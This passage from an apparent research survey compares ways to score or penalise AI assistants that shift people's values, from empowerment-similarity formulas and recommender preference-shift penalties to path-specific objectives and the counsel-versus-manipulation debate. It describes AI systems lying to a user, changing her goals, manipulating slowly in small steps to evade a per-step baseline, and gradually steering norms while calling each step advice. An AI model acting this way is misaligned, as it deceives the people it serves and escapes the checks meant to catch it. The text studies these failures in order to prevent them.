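Here $\pi_0$ is the policy of doing nothing and $P(V \mid \pi)$ is the distribution of her values under $\pi$. The first factor is her gain in power. The second is 1 if her values have the same distribution as under $\pi_0$, and approaches 0 as the overlap between the two distributions disappears. One similarity function he suggests is $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With natural logarithms, the goal change gives $D = 0.6 \ln 7 \approx 1.17$ and a similarity of 0.31.

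This works well for the electrician's case. The warning and the lie both leave her values unchanged, so the similarity is 1. The warning raises her power from 0.25 to 0.75 and scores 0.5, while the lie lowers it from 0.75 to 0.25 and scores −0.5. Cutting the link scores −0.75, and removing the option scores −0.5.

The goal change, however, scores 0, the same as doing nothing. It leaves her power at 0.75, so the similarity factor has no gain to reduce. Multiplying by the factor can shrink a gain but can't turn it into a loss. In the earlier example of a person who slips one time in ten, training that made her accurate but also made her want B would raise her power by 0.1 and score 0.031. An assistant would prefer to make her accurate without changing her wants, which scores 0.1, but if it couldn't, it would still choose this training over doing nothing. When her power falls, the factor rewards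 changing her goal, because it shrinks the loss. The option removal scores −0.5 alone but −0.16 when combined with the goal change.

Harms also wrote a separate formula for manipulation that avoids these faults:

$$\frac{1 + \text{loss of power}}{\text{sim}} - 1.$$

This comparison gives 0 if the assistant does nothing, 2.21 for the goal change, 0.75 for the link cut and 0.5 for the option removal. It therefore registers all three interventions, though the relative sizes depend on the similarity function.

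Harms acknowledged that the factor would discourage an AI from helping people change their values in ways they would endorse, even by discussing the history of philosophy. A commenter on his post added that the AI couldn't defend its principal against other manipulators, perhaps even if she asked it to. Suppose a salesman is on his way to the panel and would persuade her to want B. The baseline then includes his success, so an assistant that turned him away would lower the similarity to 0.31. If he fell ill, an assistant could raise the similarity by giving his sales pitch itself.

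Harms agreed and thought the problem was worse than the commenter had described. The AI couldn't even let its principal protect herself with general-purpose tools, such as a fortress that kept manipulators out. It might also end up manipulating her on behalf of the people who would otherwise have manipulated her themselves.

He replied by narrowing the baseline to a single time step. He imagines an AI that acts normally, except that each minute a quantum coin makes it freeze with probability $1/10^{30}$. The baseline is what she would value if it froze for that minute. An AI that had already built the fortress at her request would score well, because a minute of inaction would make almost no difference to her values. But over the years, her values might still move far from what they would have been if the AI had never acted.

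The narrower baseline also permits slow manipulation. Suppose the assistant changes her goal in sixty steps, each moving one percentage point of probability from A to B. If each step's baseline starts from where the previous step left her, the similarity never falls below 0.999 at any step. Even the product of all sixty similarities is 0.98, compared with 0.31 for the same change made at once.

Another commenter suggested that an instruction could permit a normal amount of influence. If she asked the AI to teach her philosophy, it could influence her as much as an ordinary lesson would, and it would avoid explanations that were unusually persuasive or unusually bland. Harms liked the idea but worried about how an AI might use the permitted influence. A propagandist might offer resources to any AI that gave its principal certain values, and the AI could accept without exceeding the limit.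 The commenter agreed that the kind of influence would have to be normal too.

### Penalties on preference shifts

Recommender systems raise the same problem on a large scale. A system trained to maximise long-term engagement can gain by changing users' preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose estimating these changes before deployment and penalising a system for them.

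They represent a user's preferences at time $t$ as a vector $u_t$ and an item as a vector $x_t$, so that the item's value to her is $u_t^T x_t$. A neural network learns from past recommendations and choices how preferences develop, and then simulates how they would develop under a new recommender. The designers don't have to say which changes are bad. They name some "safe shifts" that they trust and measure how far the predicted preferences depart from them:

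$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^T u_t - x_t^T u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

This is the value of the items she chose, judged by the preferences she has come to have, minus their value judged by the safe ones. Carroll and colleagues use two kinds of safe preferences: the user's initial preferences, and those she would develop if she saw random recommendations, which they use as an approximation to having no recommender. In training, they reward the system for the value of the chosen items under all three sets of preferences.

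The test used simulated users. The table compares two recommenders trained with reinforcement learning for long-term results, one without the penalty and one with it.

| Standard for judging the chosen items | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time of choice | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
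| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the users liked what they chose, but it had no value by their original standards. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%. The higher sum is weak evidence by itself, because the penalised system was trained on exactly that sum. Better evidence comes from a test in which the system trained only on the learned model of users and Carroll and colleagues judged it by the users' true preferences. The sum was still higher with the penalty, at 15.52 compared with 3.36 without it. But they designed the simulated users so that a recommender could benefit from shifting their preferences, and they don't claim that real users would respond the same way.

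For the panel, let an outcome be worth 1 to her if she wants it and 0 otherwise, and let both safe standards be what she wanted on arrival. The objective is 3 before any intervention. Suppose the goal change makes six out of seven people who arrive wanting A want B instead. Everyone gets what they now want, but only 40% get what they arrived wanting, so the objective falls to $1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.8$. The objective is 0.3 after the link cut and 2.4 after the option removal.

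This objective therefore falls in all three cases and ranks the link cut as the worst. But to compute it, the assistant has to infer what each person wants and would have wanted, and empowerment was meant to avoid that kind of inference. The objective also gives no value to options that nobody currently wants, so removing an outcome she never wanted would not lower it.

### Removing the incentive instead of the influence

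A penalty gives the assistant a reason to keep her preferences near the baseline. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove the assistant's reason to change them without giving it a reason to preserve them. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action, and they give a person's political beliefs as an example.

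Their *path-specific objective* counts an action's effects on the reward, except those that run through the delicate part. To compute it, one simulates a default action, such as doing nothing, and records how the delicate part develops. One then calculates the reward for the real action as if the delicate part had developed as recorded.

In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route is worth 1 and the short route is worth 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent could push her into the river. An ordinary agent pushes her in and collects 10. If her position counts as delicate, the agent evaluates the push as if she would still be on the path afterwards, so pushing gains nothing and it takes the long route. If she falls in by accident, the agent takes the short route, because it responds to changes that have already happened.

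The same method works for the hall with two doors. An assistant that summed her empowerment over time gained 2.1 bits by persuading her to prefer the room with eight exits. If her choice of door counts as delicate, the calculation keeps her chance of choosing door 2 at 20% whatever the assistant says, so the assistant gains nothing by persuading her. Adding seven exits to the other room still raises the total from 1.6 to 4 bits, so the assistant can gain by helping her.

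The designer has to decide what to treat as delicate. Suppose the assistant at the panel receives a reward of 1 whenever outcome B occurs. If only her wants are delicate, the goal change doesn't increase its reward, but the link cut still raises its expected reward from 0.1 to 1, because the instruction affects her press without changing her wants. If her press is delicate too, neither form of steering increases its reward. But then an assistant rewarded for her getting what she wants would have no reason to warn her about swapped wires, since a warning helps only by changing her press.

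Removing the incentive to influence someone also doesn't remove the influence. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on simulated recommenders that chose among ten topics for ten types of user, who became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific training slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. The method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. In Farquhar and colleagues' example of an unstable case, the content a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalise him, so a system that just shows him interesting content will radicalise him without any incentive to do so.

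### Finding the baseline

For a single choice, researchers can estimate the baseline by comparing people who used the assistant with a control group. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) compares manipulative AI agents with a neutral one and records how participants rate the best and the harmful options before and after the conversation. People also change their minds when nobody is trying to manipulate them. After talking about money with the neutral agent, about 17% of participants had stayed with the best option and 23% with a harmful one, which suggests that many of the others had moved. Without a control group, researchers comparing each person's ratings before and after would have attributed such moves to manipulation.

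People's ratings of an assistant are a poor substitute for this comparison. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that an AI that used personal context changed participants' decisions, but detected no change in how they rated the AI, so ratings alone would not have revealed the steering.

Even with a good control group, chance alone would produce an average distance of about 0.08 between two groups of 100 people with the panel user's habits. The distance can also understate steering, because opposite changes cancel out. If an assistant moved ten people from A to B and ten others from B to A, the distance would be zero even though the assistant had steered twenty people.

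Over longer periods, it becomes less clear which preferences to compare. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the standard model of sequential decisions so that the AI can change the person's reward function. The same outcome can then have different values under her earlier and later preferences. If she arrives wanting A and the assistant makes her want B, outcome B is worth 1 under the preferences she has when she presses and 0 under the ones she arrived with. The paper shows that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence in such settings.

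Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, question whether people have fixed preferences that an AI could leave alone. They cite an experiment in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its mortality rate, although the probabilities were identical. What someone would have wanted without the assistant may therefore depend on how the question is worded. They also point out that schools try to instil fairness and health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. They propose governing how preferences develop, so that changes are coherent, well informed, endorsed on reflection and protected from manipulation. Their proposal would allow teaching philosophy, but it again requires a way to tell manipulation from good influence.

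### Counsel and manipulation

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that there is a principled way to make this comparison. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he says that people ordinarily trace an action back to whoever's free will it came from. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, the press seems to come from Bob's will, so people conclude that Bob manipulated Ahmed. This treats a person's will as having no causes of its own, but everyone's desires have causes, including biology, circumstances and other people. The better an AI can predict how each of its remarks would change a person's desires, the less sense it makes to ask which of her choices were really hers.

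Byrnes adds that people tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. People who are good at changing others' desires usually call this inspiration or leadership. He expects that an AI with a goal of its own and a desire not to manipulate could likewise gradually shift people's norms towards its goal while classing every step as helpful advice.

True information can also change what people want, so Byrnes rejects comparison with an AI that does nothing. Another possible baseline is what she would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. An AI would then be counselling her if it moved her towards those conclusions and manipulating her if it moved her away. Byrnes thinks this baseline is worth considering, but he doubts that the conclusions are well defined and doesn't know how to train an AI to aim for them.

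He also considers an AI that informs people without caring what they end up wanting, which is close to what a path-specific objective produces. He objects that nobody can explain a new and counterintuitive idea without caring whether the listener understands it. The AI has to notice her confusion and plan how to clear it up, so it is aiming at what she will believe, and her beliefs affect her desires.

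Harms replied that his baseline concerns what a person values for its own sake, not her plans. The AI may tell her that a shop is closed, which changes her plan to go there, but it may not tell her intense stories about the suffering of pigs in order to change how much she cares about pigs. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his case and edited the essay to say so. He still thinks the distinction is too abstract to build into the brain-like AI he works on. The distinction also leaves some cases open, because the stories about pigs may be true, and people might later be glad to have heard them.

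A different reply to the problem of explanation is that the AI could aim for a person to understand the evidence and arguments fully, without aiming for a particular conclusion. At the panel, the assistant could check that she knows where each wire goes and let her decide what to press. This would rule out the lie about the wires. But the AI could still influence her conclusion by choosing which arguments to explain, so somebody would also have to check what it left out.

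Another commenter defined deception, without mentioning free will, as communicating falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give another party false beliefs, which she then acts on in a way that serves the deceiver's preferences. Byrnes answered that he had meant to leave open whether manipulation has an exact definition. The commenter's definition covers the lie at the panel, but not changing someone's goals with only true and complete statements.

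Several replies rely on the person's own judgement. One is that people can consent to being influenced, as they do in therapy or coaching. But a reader pointed out that some clients later feel their therapist manipulated them, so consent is only a prediction that the change will be welcome. A related proposal calls a change of opinion *legitimate* if, before changing her mind, she would have deferred to the later opinion, as a chess novice would copy a grandmaster's moves. Many people refuse heroin even though they expect they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change as legitimate. The proposal's author concedes that what counts as legitimate is probably as complicated as human values.

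The most detailed suggestion uses many baselines instead of one. As one commenter understood a proposal by the research group ARC Theory, an AI would consider every action open to it and the future self that each would produce. It would take an action only if these future selves, taken together, approved of it. Suppose an advertisement could persuade anyone who saw it to want a world full of paperclips. The self who saw it would approve, but most of the selves who hadn't would be appalled, so the AI wouldn't show it. The salesman at the panel no longer sets the baseline either, because the futures in which he succeeds are only some of those that count. However, the AI still needs a way to weight these futures. If one powerful experience would make her care more about cats than dogs, and no comparable experience would do the reverse, the result depends on how much weight the AI gives to the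 futures in which she has that experience.
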